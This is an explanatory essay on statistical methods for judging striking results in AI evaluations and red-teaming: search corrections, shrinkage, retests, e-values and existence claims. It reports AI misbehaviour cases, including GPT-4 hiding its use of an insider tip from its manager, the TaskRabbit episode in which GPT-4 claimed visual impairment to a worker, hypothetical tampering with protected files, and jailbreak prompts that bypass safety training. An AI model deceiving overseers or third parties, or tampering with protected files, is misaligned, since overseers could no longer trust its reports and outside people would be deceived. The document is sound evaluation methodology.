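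Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude from their experiments that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately but overrate how plausible new causes are. In the story of GAME, however, an experimenter picked out simulated noise as significant, so this conclusion may not hold for every kind of data. If it does hold for transcripts, evaluators should worry less about whether a pattern is striking and more about the explanation they attach to it. When two models give the same bizarre wrong answer, for example, a shared web page and secret coordination could have equally large Bayes factors against chance. The choice between them then depends on the prior odds, which heavily favour the web page.

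### The Occam factor

Many claims leave a detail unspecified, such as when a change happened. The Bayes factor then has to average over the possibilities, which discounts the evidence to account for the search.

Suppose an evaluator searches a year of logs and finds a rise in refusals that lasted about two weeks and was Z standard deviations above the noise. To keep the calculation simple, assume they knew how large the rise would be but not when it would come.

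1. At the best-fitting date, the data are e^(Z²/2) times as probable with the rise as without it, if the noise follows a normal distribution.
2. At other dates the fit is worse. The ratio falls away on either side in a bell curve, whose standard deviation is the uncertainty in the date. This is the resolution of the search.
3. The area under that curve is e^(Z²/2) × √(2π) × resolution.
4. If every date was equally likely beforehand, the average ratio is the area divided by the range of dates.

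Taking logarithms gives

ln B = Z²/2 − ln(range / (√(2π) × resolution)).

The fraction in the last term is the Occam factor, which penalizes a claim that would have fitted a rise at any date. With Z = 4, a range of 365 days and a resolution of 2 days, it is 365 / (2.507 × 2), or about 73. If the evaluator had named the date in advance, the Bayes factor would have been e⁸, or about 2,980. Having to search for the date reduces the Bayes factor to about 41.

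*The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (Bayer and Seljak, 2020) identifies this factor of 73 with the trial factor. It is roughly the number of distinguishable dates in the year, so it plays the same role as the number of comparisons in a Bonferroni correction. Like the Gross-Vitells trial factor, it grows with peak height, because a taller peak's position is better determined and more distinguishable positions then fit into the range.

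The match is less complete when the size of the rise is also unknown, because the evaluator must average over sizes too. To avoid a second penalty for this, Bayer and Seljak make the prior range of sizes about as wide as the observed size when a search looks only for rises. In the example, this lowers the Bayes factor from 41 to about 26. They then set the global p-value to 1/(B × Z²), which gives 1/(26 × 16), or about 0.0024. Multiplying the local p-value by 73 gives the same answer.

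Bayer and Seljak concede that a strict Bayesian might reject a prior that depends on the data. A prior range ten times as wide would reduce the Bayes factor from 26 to 2.6 without changing the p-value. So the two views' agreement is solid on where to look, but on the size of the effect it depends on a prior that Bayer and Seljak chose to make the views agree. With prior odds of 1 to 100, a Bayes factor of 26 gives the rise only about a 20% chance of being real, despite the p-value of 0.0024.

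The calculation also assumes the peaks are roughly bell-shaped. *Self-Calibrating the Look-Elsewhere Effect* (Bayer, Seljak and Robnik, 2021) notes that the averaging may need much slower simulation for more complex models.

A prior can settle some arguments about the search range by letting disputed values count in part. Grosso and colleagues ask whether the search for the Higgs boson should have counted masses below 114.4 GeV, which experiments at an earlier collider had excluded with only 95% confidence. They lean towards counting them in full, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a strong signal there. A Bayesian could instead give these masses a reduced weight.

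### Shrinking estimates towards their group

The methods so far test whether an effect exists. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, think this is usually the wrong question. They argue that in social science two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so strict false positives hardly ever occur. They worry more about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size.

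Their remedy is a hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model. It treats the true effects in a set of groups as draws from a common distribution, and it estimates the distribution and the individual effects together. This moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and noisier estimates move further, an effect called shrinkage or partial pooling. A Bonferroni correction, by contrast, leaves the estimate unchanged and widens the interval around it.

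Suppose a red team runs many scenarios, and in one of them the model misbehaves 12 percentage points more often than average, with a standard error of 5. Suppose also that the true scenario effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If we know the average precisely, the best estimate for this scenario is

12 × τ² / (τ² + 5²).

If τ is 3, the multiplier is 9/34 and the estimate shrinks to 3.2 points, with a posterior standard deviation of 2.6. If τ is 10, the multiplier is 100/125 and the estimate is 9.6 points, with a posterior standard deviation of 4.5. The chance that the scenario is really below average is about 11% when τ is 3 and under 2% when τ is 10.

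The red team can estimate τ from the other scenarios. The variance of the observed scores is the true variance plus the noise variance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5.8, the true variance is 5.8² − 5², or about 9, so τ is about 3. If they have a standard deviation of 11.2, τ is about 10.

The formula doesn't include the number of scenarios, so the estimate is the same even if the red team chose this one because it was the worst of 200. If τ is 3, scenarios that come out 12 points above average have true effects that average 3.2 points, because scenarios with true effects near zero that scored high by chance far outnumber those with true effects of 12. Shrinkage already corrects for this, so the estimate needs no further discount for being the worst result. More scenarios help only by giving a better estimate of τ.

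Gelman and colleagues tested the idea on a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in eight schools. The best school's raw gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the hierarchical model shrank it to 11. They then simulated the study 1,000 times with true effects that had a standard deviation of 5 points and compared every pair of schools.

| | Separate estimates, no correction | Hierarchical model |
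|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the right direction | 63% | 89% |

The simulation somewhat favoured the model because it drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumed. It still shows that shrinkage can prevent false alarms without anyone counting comparisons. When Gelman and colleagues doubled the standard deviation of the true effects, the hierarchical model found six times as many significant differences, and 96% of them were in the right direction.

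A hierarchical model also shrinks estimates less when the groups really do differ. One analysis of mathematics scores from the American states compared a hierarchical model with a correction that controlled the false discovery rate. The states differed by far more than noise could explain, and the hierarchical model supported more confident comparisons than the correction did.

### What AI evaluators have fitted

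The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has released software for this approach. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with few data points. They say these models need no adjustment for multiple comparisons because they estimate everything at once. Their three fitted examples all use AI models that are now old.

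In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and put its overall accuracy midway between the two. A plain average over all the questions would have been much closer to the reasoning score. The second compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on the coding benchmark DS-1000 and the reading benchmark BoolQ. Ordinary significance tests found the same two differences, but the hierarchical model showed more clearly that the gap on BoolQ was smaller.

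The third example used 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Most success rates were close to 0% or 100%, because a model that solved a task once usually solved it every time. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, fitted the data much better than one that did not allow for this clumping. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

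These examples show that the method works on evaluation data, but they hardly test whether it protects against chance findings. In the first two, the samples were so large that the estimates barely moved. The prior in the first example gave 95% probability to the standard deviation of the two domains' true scores being below roughly five percentage points, whereas the actual gap was 37 points. Thousands of questions outweighed the prior, but with 20 questions per domain it would have pulled the scores most of the way together. This mismatch shows why it matters to check what a prior implies before fitting, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend. They answer the general complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that a stated prior is open to criticism.

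In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on a related method in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The paper fits generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. A mixed model treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a common distribution, so it shrinks noisy estimates of difficulty in the same way, even without Bayesian priors.

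NIST's summary, *New Report*, states that the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but required stronger assumptions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on that wider population. The mixed models also separated variation across repeated attempts at the same question from variation between questions, which an average conceals. Language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they were more consistent when repeating the same question, but their scores varied more between questions. A striking score on a handful of table questions may therefore reflect those particular questions more than the task as a whole.

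Other researchers have skipped corrections because their models were hierarchical. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific claims, cites Gelman and colleagues to justify this. Its models pooled the participants and the conclusions they read. That protects against a fluke from one odd participant, but it would not shrink a difference between fixed groups, such as scientists and language models, unless the models pooled the groups too. Using Bayesian methods isn't enough to justify skipping corrections either. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes the status of repeated Bayesian tests as unclear unless the model is hierarchical.

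### Which scenarios to pool

Shrinkage needs a group to shrink towards, and choosing one is the reference-class problem again. In the red-teaming example, the estimate of 3.2 points came from pooling the scenario with all the others. Suppose the scenario's instructions pressed the model to finish no matter what, and we pool it only with others of that kind, which average 8 points above the rest, again with a true standard deviation of 3. The estimate is now 8 + (9/34) × (12 − 8), or about 9.1 points, nearly three times the earlier estimate from the same scenario data.

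Gelman and colleagues accept that pooling makes sense only if nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one group's effect to exceed another's. If there is such a reason, the model should include it. The red team could include pressure as a predictor, so that each scenario's estimate shrinks towards the average for its own level of pressure. Gelman and colleagues also point out that classical corrections treat every comparison symmetrically, so the first view rests on a similar assumption, though less explicitly.

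This is a fair reply when there are plenty of scenarios. The red team can fit the model with and without the predictor and check which version better predicts results left out of the fit. The reply helps much less when only two or three scenarios resemble the striking one, because the data then provide very little information about their average or spread. Gelman and colleagues admit that structured problems are hard. They would not want to treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and ethnic group as interchangeable, and they leave better models for such cases to further research.

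### The one real defect

A red team may care less about typical scenarios than about a single trigger that makes a model behave terribly, and shrinkage can hide such a trigger. Suppose one scenario comes out 30 points above average, with the same standard error of 5. If τ is 3, the formula shrinks it to 7.9 points. But a result six standard errors above the average is poor evidence for a modest effect, and suggests that this scenario doesn't belong with the others.

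A mixture prior allows for that. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 3 in 99% of scenarios and 30 in the remaining 1%, which contain a defect. The table gives the results for three observed deviations.

| Observed deviation | Estimate with the normal prior | Estimate with the mixture prior | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.5% |
| 20 points | 5.3 | 10.4 | 36% |
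| 30 points | 7.9 | 29.2 | 99.8% |

The mixture prior leaves the 30-point result almost unchanged but still shrinks the 12-point one. A heavy-tailed prior, which gives very large effects more probability than a normal distribution does, has a similar effect without dividing scenarios into two kinds.

Such priors can still discount a striking result. Gelman and colleagues describe a study that reported that 52% of very attractive parents' babies were girls, against 44% for other parents, with p = 0.015. They counted 20 comparisons that its author could have made. Known differences in sex ratios are typically below one percentage point. A reanalysis with a heavy-tailed prior gave only a 58% probability that attractive parents have more daughters, and estimated the difference at well under one percentage point.

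The mixture prior only partly answers the objection, because a real defect that shows up as a 12-point deviation still looks like luck. That deviation has a Bayes factor of only about 1.5 in favour of a defect, so it raises the probability of one only slightly. Even if that probability is just 1.5%, the red team should follow up if missing a defect would be more than about 70 times as bad as having to check.

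The weak point is the 1% prior. If the red team had started from 5%, the probability of a defect at 12 points would be 7%. Estimating the prior would take a record of many past scenarios in which someone had established whether a defect was present, and few teams have such a record for rare and serious behaviours.

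## The third view: test the pattern on fresh data

On the third view, a pattern found by searching is only a hypothesis, and evaluators should learn how much of it was luck by testing it on fresh data, meaning data that played no part in suggesting it. They can do this without counting the comparisons in the original search or agreeing on prior odds. For example, an evaluator who has no idea how common defects are can still run the suspicious scenario again.

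### Why a retest needs no correction for the search

Suppose the evaluator who ran 1,350 comparisons picks the most striking gap between two models on one benchmark and tests both models on new questions of the same kind. If the models are equally good, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less on the new questions is 5%, however many comparisons the original gap was picked from, because the luck that made it stand out affected only the old results. This holds as long as the new data are independent of the old and the evaluator decides what to test, and how, before looking at the new data.

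An evaluator who retests several leads must correct for the number of retests. With 20 leads, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, which is much easier to meet than the 0.000037 required for 1,350 comparisons.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) combined the two steps. Many models receive the current date in their system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million possible dates for ones that would disrupt a model's answers, using six models and four benchmarks. For each of the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, an algorithm used 32 questions to find candidate dates, and the researchers picked the candidate that lowered accuracy most on another 32. They found a date that lowered accuracy for 14 of the pairs. On 96 fresh questions, five of the 14 dates raised accuracy instead. Three others lowered it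 by 19 to 28 percentage points, and these losses remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests. Correcting for all 3.7 million dates would have required a p-value of about 0.00000001.

Suppose that one of the 1,350 gaps is real, that it would average five standard deviations in the full data, and that the comparisons are independent. The table gives the approximate chance of confirming the real gap under three plans.

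| Plan | Chance of confirming the real gap |
|---|---|
| Use all the data once and correct for 1,350 comparisons | 81% |
| Search half the data and retest the best 20 gaps on the other half | 60% |
| Search all the data and retest the best 20 gaps on equally large new samples | 97% |

Splitting the data does worst because the real gap averages only 3.5 standard deviations in each half. If no more data are available, the first view's correction is therefore the better choice, provided the evaluator can count the comparisons. If more data are available, retesting takes little extra work, because rerunning 20 of 1,350 comparisons adds only about 1.5% to the work of the search. Retesting also works when nobody can count the comparisons, such as when someone reads transcripts for a week and finds one of them striking.

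Physicists have long treated weaker results this way. Rosenfeld, whose 1968 survey estimated how many bumps the field was producing, wrote that for an experimenter a bump below about five standard deviations "constitutes only a call for a repeat of the experiment". Grosso and colleagues give automated anomaly searches the same role today, which is to choose specific signals for physicists to look for in independent data.

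### Rothman's case against routine correction

Some researchers would skip the correction even in the original search. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman objected that corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real associations. He also thought corrections rested on the strange premise that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe, when empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. He argued that scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

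In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, Rothman (2014) restated the case with a qualification. If scientists were studying random numbers, every significant result would be a false positive and corrections would make sense. Research on psychic phenomena may be close to that, but real effects are common in research on what drugs do to the body. Scans of genetic variants may lie somewhere between. Rothman objects that people apply corrections without estimating how common each kind of error is or how much harm it does. He considers a Bayesian analysis easier to defend, a position close to the second view.

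Part of the 1990 argument is wrong. As Andrew Frane points out in a reply, the Bonferroni correction doesn't assume that chance explains everything, because it limits the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. But the point about trade-offs still holds, and it matters for AI evaluation. An uncorrected search at p = 0.05 through 1,350 comparisons of equally good models would produce about 68 false leads. Retesting them all is manageable if each takes an hour of computing, but publishing them without retesting would mislead a lot of people. Rothman's policy therefore depends on somebody doing the retests.

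### The winter-break claim

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was leaving parts of tasks for them to finish. On 8 December, OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and was looking into the problem (Science Times, 2023). Some users proposed that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* described this "winter break hypothesis" as unproven but no stranger than other things known about the chatbot.

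Rob Lynch, a developer, tested it three days later, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Lynch's post. Lynch repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. The 477 completions for each month averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% fewer. A t-test, the standard test for comparing two averages, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

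Searching alone is a poor explanation for a p-value that small. A Bonferroni correction would raise it to 0.05 only after about 219,000 comparisons (0.05 / (2.28 × 10⁻⁷)). Even if Lynch had made 66,000 unreported comparisons, covering all 66 pairs of months on ten measures with a hundred prompts, the corrected p-value would have been 0.015. The test cost about $28, according to the Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, so 219,000 separate tests would have cost about $6 million.

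The next day Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, posted that the result still did not reproduce "at N=240". He did not specify in the post whether this meant 240 completions per month or 240 in total. The Ximalaya account also describes an unnamed user's attempt with 80 completions per month, using ChainForge, a program Arawjo created. This may have been an earlier stage of the same retest. If so, 240 is probably also the number per month.

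How much the failure matters depends on the retest's power, which is its chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Lynch's p-value corresponds to a difference of about 5.2 standard errors, so the standard error was about 41 characters and individual completions had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. The table assumes the same standard deviation in the retest. Results that attract attention tend to be overestimates, and the last column allows for this.

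| Completions per month | Power if the true difference is 212 characters | Power if it is 106 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 96% | 45% |
| 120 | 74% | 25% |
| 80 | 56% | 18% |

If Arawjo had 240 completions per month, an effect as large as Lynch's would very probably have shown up, but one half as large could easily have been missed. A non-significant result can also be consistent with Lynch's. With 240 completions per month, differences of up to about 113 characters would have been non-significant. A difference of 113 would have been only 1.4 standard errors from Lynch's, too close to count as a conflict, while a difference of zero would have been three standard errors away. Arawjo's post gave no averages. The attempt with 80 completions had a p-value of about 0.089, which corresponds to a difference of about 170 characters. If December was again the shorter month, that looks more like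 weak support for Lynch than a refutation.

Arawjo's objection to the original result, that a t-test is invalid because response lengths are not normally distributed, is mistaken for samples of this size. A t-test needs the averages to be roughly normal, and teaching slides from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS call this a "fair bet" when samples are large enough. The average of hundreds of independent completions is nearly normal even if individual lengths are skewed, and when two equally large groups have a similar skew, most of it cancels in the difference between their averages. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such approximations often fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, but Lynch had 477 per month. The exact p-value may be wrong, since extreme p-values are sensitive to the shape of the distribution, but it would have to be too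 small by a factor of more than 200,000 for the result to lose significance.

*Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo also ran a test suited to non-normal data and again found no difference. That result is better evidence against the claim than the objection to the t-test, though it is likewise uncertain whether the test had enough power to detect a difference.

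Lynch's study is weak mainly because it used a single prompt and two months. The p-value is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that changing the month made no difference to the length of answers to that prompt, but almost any edit to a prompt might make some difference. When Zahran and colleagues compared ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, a typical change of date switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, and the length of individual answers changed by between 5% and 27% on average, depending on the model. They had the models always choose the most likely next word, so these figures overstate how much an average over many random samples would change. The month had the most influence on the Llama models and the year on two others.

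If every month shifts the length of completions a little for no seasonal reason, December completions will be shorter than May completions half the time. A test of the winter-break claim would need to compare all twelve months across several dozen prompts and check whether completions were consistently shorter in the winter months. Collecting another 10,000 completions of Lynch's prompt would not have helped.

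### New samples, new prompts and new models

Fresh data can therefore mean several things, and each supports a different claim.

Drawing new samples from the same prompts tests whether a model tends to behave in a certain way on them. This is the natural first check on the 50 most alarming transcripts from an automated audit, since some will be there only because of chance variation in the model's output or the judge's scoring. Zahran and colleagues show how much selected results can weaken after even a small change. They started with 786 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safety training. All had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with one date in the system prompt. All 786 worked again with that date, but only between 68% and 85% worked with each of eight other plausible dates. More than half failed on at least one of those eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them.

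Samples from a hosted model may also differ because they were collected at different times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, tested one model repeatedly under fixed conditions and found daily and weekly cycles. An evaluator who compares completions collected last month for the May prompt with completions collected today for the December prompt could mistake such a cycle for an effect of the prompt. Alternating the two prompts during the retest avoids this.

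New prompts test whether the pattern holds for a whole kind of task. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% in March to 2% in June. All their test numbers were prime. The newsletter AI Snake Oil tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version labelled nearly all of them prime, while the June version labelled nearly all of them composite. GPT-4 had been bad at the task all along, and only its usual guess had changed. New samples from the original questions would have confirmed the apparent collapse. Because samples from one prompt resemble one another, the precision of a retest with new prompts depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of samples.

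Trying a pattern on new models tests whether it holds for language models in general. The dates that Zahran and colleagues found could lower the accuracy of the two Llama models by up to 36.5 points, but the other four models showed no significant loss. Someone who had studied only Llama might have announced a general weakness. Likewise, finding that a current model writes just as much in December as in May would be very weak evidence about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. Developers also retire old versions of hosted models, and outsiders can then no longer retest claims about them.

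None of these retests rules out a cause that also affects the new data, such as a scoring script that cannot parse one model's formatting.

### Writing the plan down first

A retest can turn into another search if the evaluator adjusts it after seeing the results. For example, measuring answer length in characters, words and lines, then reporting only the lowest p-value, can raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to as much as 14%. Evaluators can guard against this by preregistering the retest, which means recording the plan before collecting the data. For an AI evaluation, the plan should name the exact model version, the prompts or the rule for writing them, the number of samples, the measure and the statistical test. It should also state what result would count against the hypothesis.

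*Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a study of base language models, includes a small example of such a test. Base models continue a text and have had no training as assistants. Exploratory experiments suggested that forcing a change of subject at regular intervals made the text more surprising to a judge. The researchers had formed some of their questions after seeing earlier results, so they wrote ten new opening premises, chose a new random seed and recorded four predictions in their laboratory notebook before generating the new texts. They named one prediction as primary so that they could not later present whichever of the four did best as the main result. The primary prediction held, and the surprise rating rose by 1.48 (p = 0.003).

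If a plan is kept in a private notebook, readers have to trust that it was written before the test. A public registry is better because it gives the plan a date that others can check. But an evaluator can run an AI test, see the result and register the plan on the same day, which is mostly not a problem in drug trials because they take years. One safeguard is to register a prediction about data that don't exist yet, such as next year's competition problems or an unreleased model. Another is to have a different team run the test.

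### How a test set stops being fresh

Machine-learning researchers usually keep some data aside as a holdout set, only for testing, but in practice they use the same set many times. If they fix the list of models to test in advance, an ordinary correction for multiple tests is enough. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study adaptive analysis, the harder case in which each choice depends on earlier results from the same data.

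A leaderboard for 1,000 true-or-false questions shows why adaptive choices are worse. Someone who knows nothing submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees each score. The luckiest sheet will typically score about 54%. But the guesser can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and then taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%, although it would get about 50% on new questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in 2015. Honest researchers can do something similar by accident when they keep changes that raise a score and discard those that lower it.

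Dwork and colleagues give a simple way to correct for reusing a holdout set. If the analyst has received k bits of information from the set, there are at most 2^k possible histories. Each could have led to a different next test, so the correction has to cover all of those tests. After ten yes-or-no answers there are 1,024 possible histories, and a threshold of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, keeps the chance of a false positive on the next test to at most 5%. If the analyst had planned 11 tests in advance, the threshold would have been 0.05/11, or about 0.0045.

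It follows that a holdout set lasts longer if it reveals less. Suppose an analyst asks 100 yes-or-no questions and at most two of the answers are "no". There are then only 5,051 possible histories, compared with about 10³⁰ if any pattern of answers were possible. Dwork and colleagues built an algorithm called Thresholdout on a related principle:

1. The analyst proposes a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the holdout set.
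2. If the two values are close, the algorithm confirms only that they are close.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout value with random noise added.

The number of questions it can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst doesn't propose too many quantities that fit the training data but not the holdout set.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism applies the idea to leaderboards. It reports a new score only if the score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the best score so far is 50% and the margin is five points, the chance that any of the 100 random sheets would get a new score is only about 8%, so the guesser would usually learn nothing to build on. But real improvements smaller than the margin also go unreported.

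Researchers later checked how much reusing test sets had distorted results in practice. In 2019 Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that had been reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 one. But models that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, and their advantage was generally larger. If reuse had been the main problem, much of that advantage should have disappeared. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. In the same year, Roelofs and others examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see scores from one test set and the final ranking uses another. They found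 little evidence of serious overfitting. This suggests that the true-or-false attack is closer to a worst case than to normal research practice.

Language models pose an additional problem because their training data may include the test questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. The MathArena project, started in 2025, tests models on competition problems soon after they appear, and its researchers found strong signs of contamination on the 2024 AIME problems. Retests also need careful statistics. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* identifies gaps in the analysis of a widely shared 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which retested models on GSM8K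 problems with the names and numbers changed.

### Watching results as they arrive

Evaluators often look at results while a test is still running and stop when they see something significant. Each look is another chance of a false positive. With ten equally spaced looks at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Grosso and colleagues note that the highest significance seen while watching chance data grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 log log n) standard deviations for n observations. For a million observations that is about 2.3, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96 but is far below the physicists' threshold of five.

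One remedy, common in clinical trials, is to plan a few looks at the data in advance and use stricter thresholds for them. Another is to use an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. It works like the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and making a series of bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so a large profit is unlikely.

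Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model tampers with protected files in more than 5% of trials, and bets on a rate of 20%. Each trial with tampering multiplies the e-value by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each trial without it multiplies the e-value by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.842. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair.

| Trials so far | Trials with tampering | e-value |
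|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 16.4 |
| 24 | 4 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 32.9 |

Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the evaluator checks it after every trial. They can therefore stop at the 25th trial and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. If they had run out of money after 20 trials, another team could have continued from the e-value of 16.4, even if it joined only because the result looked promising.

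The evaluator has to choose the bet before seeing the trials, and a bad choice can miss a real effect. If the true rate is 20%, this bet needs about 25 trials on average to reach 20. If the true rate is 8%, the e-value tends to shrink and will probably never reach 20, even though the model does tamper more than 5% of the time. A bet on 8% would reach it, but only after about 390 trials on average. E-values also have to be corrected for a search. An evaluator who picks the largest of 1,350 e-values has to divide it by 1,350 or start again from 1 on fresh data.

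## The fourth view: one striking transcript can be evidence by itself

Corrections, prior odds and retests all guard against mistaking a chance result for a real effect. On the fourth view, some claims don't need this protection. If a developer states that its model never tampers with protected files, and a red team finds one genuine transcript in which it does, the statement is false no matter how long the team searched.

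### Existence claims

An existence claim is a claim that a model can produce some behaviour at least once. If the null hypothesis is true, the model never produces that behaviour, so the probability of a genuine transcript showing it is zero. Multiplying zero by a trial factor of 1,350 still gives zero, so no discount for the search is needed.

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn made a claim of this kind about GPT-4. They gave it an insider tip while it managed a simulated stock portfolio, and it sometimes hid its use of the tip from its manager. One of its reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) included the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research like this, quotes the study's caveat. Because the study covered a single example, Scheurer and colleagues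 drew no conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice and said they would "treat this as an existence proof".

The transcript has to be genuine, and a large search makes that harder to guarantee. A judge that wrongly flags one transcript in 1,000 will flag about ten in a search of 10,000, even if the model never misbehaves. The look-elsewhere effect therefore still applies to the judge's flags, although reading the ten transcripts is usually enough to deal with it.

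An existence claim can also be true but almost uninformative. Language models typically give almost every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so a model can produce nearly any short text if someone samples it often enough. A model that answers two-option questions at random will pick the power-seeking option half the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a long transcript. If a model gets around an access restriction in twenty steps that each depend on the last, a single transcript is good evidence that the model has the skill.

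### Rare behaviour and heavy use

Existence claims matter partly because people use popular models so much. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing this at least once in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

| Samples | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A developer who tests 1,000 samples will probably see nothing. With a million uses a day, there will be about 100 cases a day.

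A test that finds no cases is correspondingly weak evidence of safety. If the true rate is p, the chance of no cases in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (because ln 20 ≈ 3). Zero cases in n samples therefore rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. If all 318 transcripts from an automated audit like the one in *AuditBench* were clean and independent, the rate could still be as high as 0.9%. Even after 10,000 clean samples, a model used a million times a day could still produce about 300 cases a day.

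Random testing is thus a slow way to find rare failures, so red-teamers have good reason to search for them deliberately. But the cases they find can't be used in these formulas, which assume that the samples resemble ordinary use.

### The case against anecdotes

In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published their critique of research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected feats like this without estimating how often they would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers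 had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

"Water bird" has the same problem as the most alarming of 318 transcripts. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research also relies on selected anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has unclear theory and describes its findings in exaggerated terms. They don't apply every criticism to every study or argue that scheming is impossible.

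They also anticipate the reply that anecdotes are good enough for worst-case thinking. If a tennis player calls an opponent's serve out when it was in, the player may be cheating or mistaken, and one call cannot settle which. This is a good argument against using one call to judge whether, or how often, the player cheats. But one replay is enough to show that the call was wrong, and many red-teaming claims are likewise only that a model did something at least once.

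### The TaskRabbit story

The field's best-known anecdote comes from the system card for GPT-4, where OpenAI described its testing. In the popular version, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired. Cox's Vice article, *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, reported the story from OpenAI's description.

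Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher, not the model, suggested TaskRabbit, and that a researcher also did the browsing because the model couldn't. They add that the transcript isn't public, but this is mostly wrong. ARC Evals, which ran the test, published much of it in *The TaskRabbit example*, with the exact prompts and account details removed.

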